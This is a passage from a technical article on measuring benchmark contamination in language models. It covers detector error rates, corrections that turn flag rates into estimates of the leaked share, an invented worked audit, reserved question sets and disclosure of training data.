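- **True-positive rate by duplicate count.** At a 5% false-positive rate, Min-K%++ catches roughly 9% of MMLU questions with one copy in the larger Hubble model's training data and 72% of those with 16. An average over all the counts would describe neither case.
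- **Smallest detectable exposed fraction.** Without it, a reader can't tell a clean benchmark from a test that was too weak.
- **Models used for calibration.** Their size, training data and the stage of the leak all affect the error rates. Braun recommends calibrating within the same model family and at a similar scale, and expects that a curve fitted to a model with 410 million parameters will not transfer to one with 70 billion.
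- **Number of tests run.** An auditor who tests 20 clean benchmarks independently at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

For audits with many tests, Braun recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/k, where i is its position in the list, and flags that result and all those before it. If only one of MMLU's 57 subjects looks suspicious, its p-value has to be below about 0.0009 to be flagged.

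### Zero false positives is not a rate of zero

Suppose that a detector flags none of n clean questions. If its true false-positive rate is f and the questions are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 60 questions this is 4.9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 clean questions with no flags.

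Testing the same questions on more models helps less than it seems to. Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for exact match rests on zero flags in 420 combinations of seven models and 60 AIME problems, treated as independent. If k models each answer n questions, and the results for any two models on the same question have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective sample size is 420 when r = 0 and 60 when r = 1. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 150 and an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate.

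Without any flags, r can't be estimated. When the models received 80% of each problem, Anand's rates imply 36 false positives in total, eight of them for the model with the most. Those 36 flags could involve as few as eight different problems or as many as 36. Publishing the flags for each problem would show the actual number.

If the detector raised any flags, an auditor can compute an interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping all the models' results on each question together. If it raised none, every resample gives zero, so it is safer to use the formula above with the number of distinct questions. Another statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, can allow for questions that are unusually easy or hard for every model. NIST has tested it on results from 22 frontier models.

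Uncertainty about the controls can change a test's conclusion. Braun's own detector tests a model's internal activations for contamination and subtracts a baseline estimated from clean items. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated that baseline as known. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits of the clean items, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the finding.

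### From a flag rate to an exposed share

The share of questions a detector flags is usually not the share that leaked. Suppose a fraction α of the questions leaked, and the detector has a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f. The expected share of flagged questions is p = αt + (1 − α)f, so

α = (p − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The mixture model of Shihab and colleagues leads to the same formula when each question's score is 1 if it is flagged and 0 if not.

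If a detector with a 5% false-positive rate and a 22% true-positive rate flags 10% of a benchmark, the leaked fraction α is 5/17, or about 29%. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is about 294 leaked questions. The detector flags about 65 of them, along with about 35 clean questions, and misses the other 229.

The estimate is very sensitive to the error rates. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the 10% flag rate.

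| Assumption | Estimated exposed share |
|---|---|
| 5% false positives, 22% true positives | 29% |
| False-positive rate is 3% | 37% |
| False-positive rate is 8% | 14% |
| False-positive rate is 10% | 0% |
| True-positive rate is 9%, as for one copy of each leaked question | 125%, which is impossible |
| True-positive rate is 72%, as for 16 copies | 7% |

The true-positive rates are rough figures for Min-K%++ on the larger Hubble model, where 22% corresponds to four copies. An auditor rarely knows the duplicate count, so the result should be a range of estimates. The impossible value is also informative, because the detector would flag only 9% of the questions on average if every one had leaked once. A flag rate well above that would point to heavier exposure or an error in the assumed rates.

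Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 benchmark questions, and error rates measured on 200 clean and 200 exposed questions, the 95% interval around the 29% runs from about 10% to 49%. The interval is this wide mostly because the calculation divides by t − f, which is only 0.17. A detector that better separated clean from exposed questions would give a much more precise estimate.

Shihab and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative, a lower limit on the exposed share that holds for any distribution of scores. It subtracts a margin for sampling error from the gap in flag rates between the benchmark and the clean controls, adds a margin to the gap between the exposed and clean controls, and divides the first result by the second. With 1,000 questions in each of the three groups, the limit is zero unless the benchmark's flag rate exceeds that of the clean controls by nearly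 10 percentage points. In the example the difference is 5 points, so the method can't show that any questions leaked. Even if all the questions had leaked and the detector flagged 22% of them, the lower limit would be only 27%.

Published contamination rates often lack these corrections. An NE2NE analysis, reported by IT Brief UK, found an "overall contamination rate" of 57.3% across 17 models and 18 benchmarks, using a test in which models fill in missing words. Models can often guess a missing word from its context, so the false-positive rate could be substantial. If the test catches 90% of exposed questions, the true share of exposed questions would be 62% with a false-positive rate of 5% and 35% with a rate of 40%. The analysis covered 4,590 pairs of a model and a question. If every model answered the same questions, the analysis used only 270 distinct questions, or 15 per benchmark.

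### A completed example

In this invented audit, the benchmark's developers have published 1,000 questions and withheld another 400, chosen at random. The auditor uses 200 of the withheld questions to set the threshold and the other 200 to measure the false-positive rate.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Unit tested | Whole benchmark: share of 1,000 distinct questions flagged, compared with the share of clean controls flagged |
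| Access | Token probabilities; Min-K%++ on the question and its correct answer |
| Threshold | 95th percentile of scores on 200 reserved questions, fixed before scoring the benchmark |
| False-positive rate | 10 of the other 200 reserved questions, or 5% (95% interval 3% to 9%); AUROC of a blind word-count baseline, 0.51 |
| True-positive rate | 9% at 1 copy (6% to 14%), 22% at 4 copies (17% to 28%), 72% at 16 copies (65% to 78%), from 200 exposed questions at each count |
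| Smallest detectable exposed fraction | At 1 copy, none; at 4 copies, 25%; at 16 copies, 6% (80% power, 5% significance level) |
| Calibration model | One contaminated model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens; the audited model is the same size but trained on 15 trillion tokens |
| Tests run | Three, one for each benchmark in the audit |
| Finding | 58 of 1,000 questions flagged, or 5.8%; p ≈ 0.4 |

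The smallest detectable fractions come from the formula α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m_eff). For flags, the signal strength e is (t − f) / √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.78 at four copies. With 1,000 benchmark questions and 200 controls, m_eff is 167, so α_min at four copies is about 25%. An auditor should check these figures by simulation, because Shihab and colleagues found this kind of formula somewhat optimistic.

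The finding would support a statement such as this one:

> We found no evidence that the model had trained on this benchmark. If it memorizes text about as readily as our calibration model, our test had an 80% chance of detecting a leak of a quarter of the questions with four exact copies of each. The test could not reliably detect single copies, even of every question, and we did not measure its power to detect paraphrases.

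It would not support the claim that the benchmark is uncontaminated. If each leaked question had four copies, the corrected estimate of the share of questions exposed is about 5%, but its 95% interval reaches 24%. The condition about memorization also matters, because the audited model trained on 30 times as much text and each copy may have left a weaker trace.

A negative result does not rule out even a leak of the stated size. Suppose the auditor initially saw a 30% chance of such a leak and a 70% chance of no leak. If the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers the chance of a leak to about 8%.

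### Keeping a random twin set

The example depends on the 400 reserved questions, which few benchmarks have. Braun proposes that benchmark developers set aside a random part of every new benchmark before release, then publish it separately or share it on request with people who agree not to redistribute it. Because the reserved questions are chosen at random, they are a fair comparison, and nobody has to argue that they are well matched. Once a whole benchmark has been released, it is too late to do this, and anyone who wants a comparison set has to commission new questions and argue that they match the originals, as with the 1,000 problems of GSM1k.

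The main drawback of reserving questions is a smaller public benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and exposure shifts a detector's average score by half a standard deviation. If 100 questions are reserved, the smallest leak an auditor can reliably detect is 52% of the public part. Reserving 200 lowers this to 39%, and reserving 500 lowers it to 31%. A small reserve therefore reveals only large leaks unless the detector is strong.

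An auditor can also use a twin set to check models that reveal only their answers, by comparing accuracy on the public and reserved questions. With 800 public questions, 200 reserved ones and accuracy near 50%, this comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more. The gap also understates inflation if exposure to some questions helps with others. If a fraction f of the public questions leaked, raising accuracy by g points on those questions and by h points on all others, including the reserved ones, the gap is only f(g − h). In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, g and h were about equal, so the gap would have been close to zero.

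Reserved questions are difficult to keep secret. To test a closed model, an auditor usually has to send them to the developer's servers, and the developer could later train on them. Evaluators may have to limit how often they use the set, or retire questions after use.

In July 2026, NIST announced a program that tests models on data their developers can't access, starting with models that process images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A fully hidden test removes much of the need for a contamination detector, but outside researchers can't check its questions for mistakes.

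Braun also recommends adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove a benchmark file from their data. BIG-bench has one, but ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not. A canary takes almost no effort to add, but it does not help when someone copies the questions without the string.

### Disclosure before detection

Zarzecki and colleagues, whose trials found many wrong verdicts, conclude that a transparent record of the training data is the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark, and that statistical tests should supplement it. The case for this is strong. Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data and the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's because the developers had published the data. A search of the data can also show which questions leaked, in what form and how often, which a test of the model's behavior usually can't.

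Publishing the full data can reveal methods that competitors want to copy, and the data may include copyrighted or personal text. Publishing only overlap statistics avoids most of these problems, but readers then have to trust the developer's records, which can be wrong even when the developer is trying to be open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. A correction in November 2025 disclosed that the training data had also included the public test set. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

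Overlap statistics also need error rates. A statement such as "We removed all 13-gram matches" specifies the detector and threshold but not how many reworded questions remain. A developer could add exact copies, paraphrases and translations of test questions to a sample of its corpus, run its usual filter, and publish the share of each that remained. This is probably the easiest error rate for a closed developer to provide, since it requires no model training and reveals none of the corpus.
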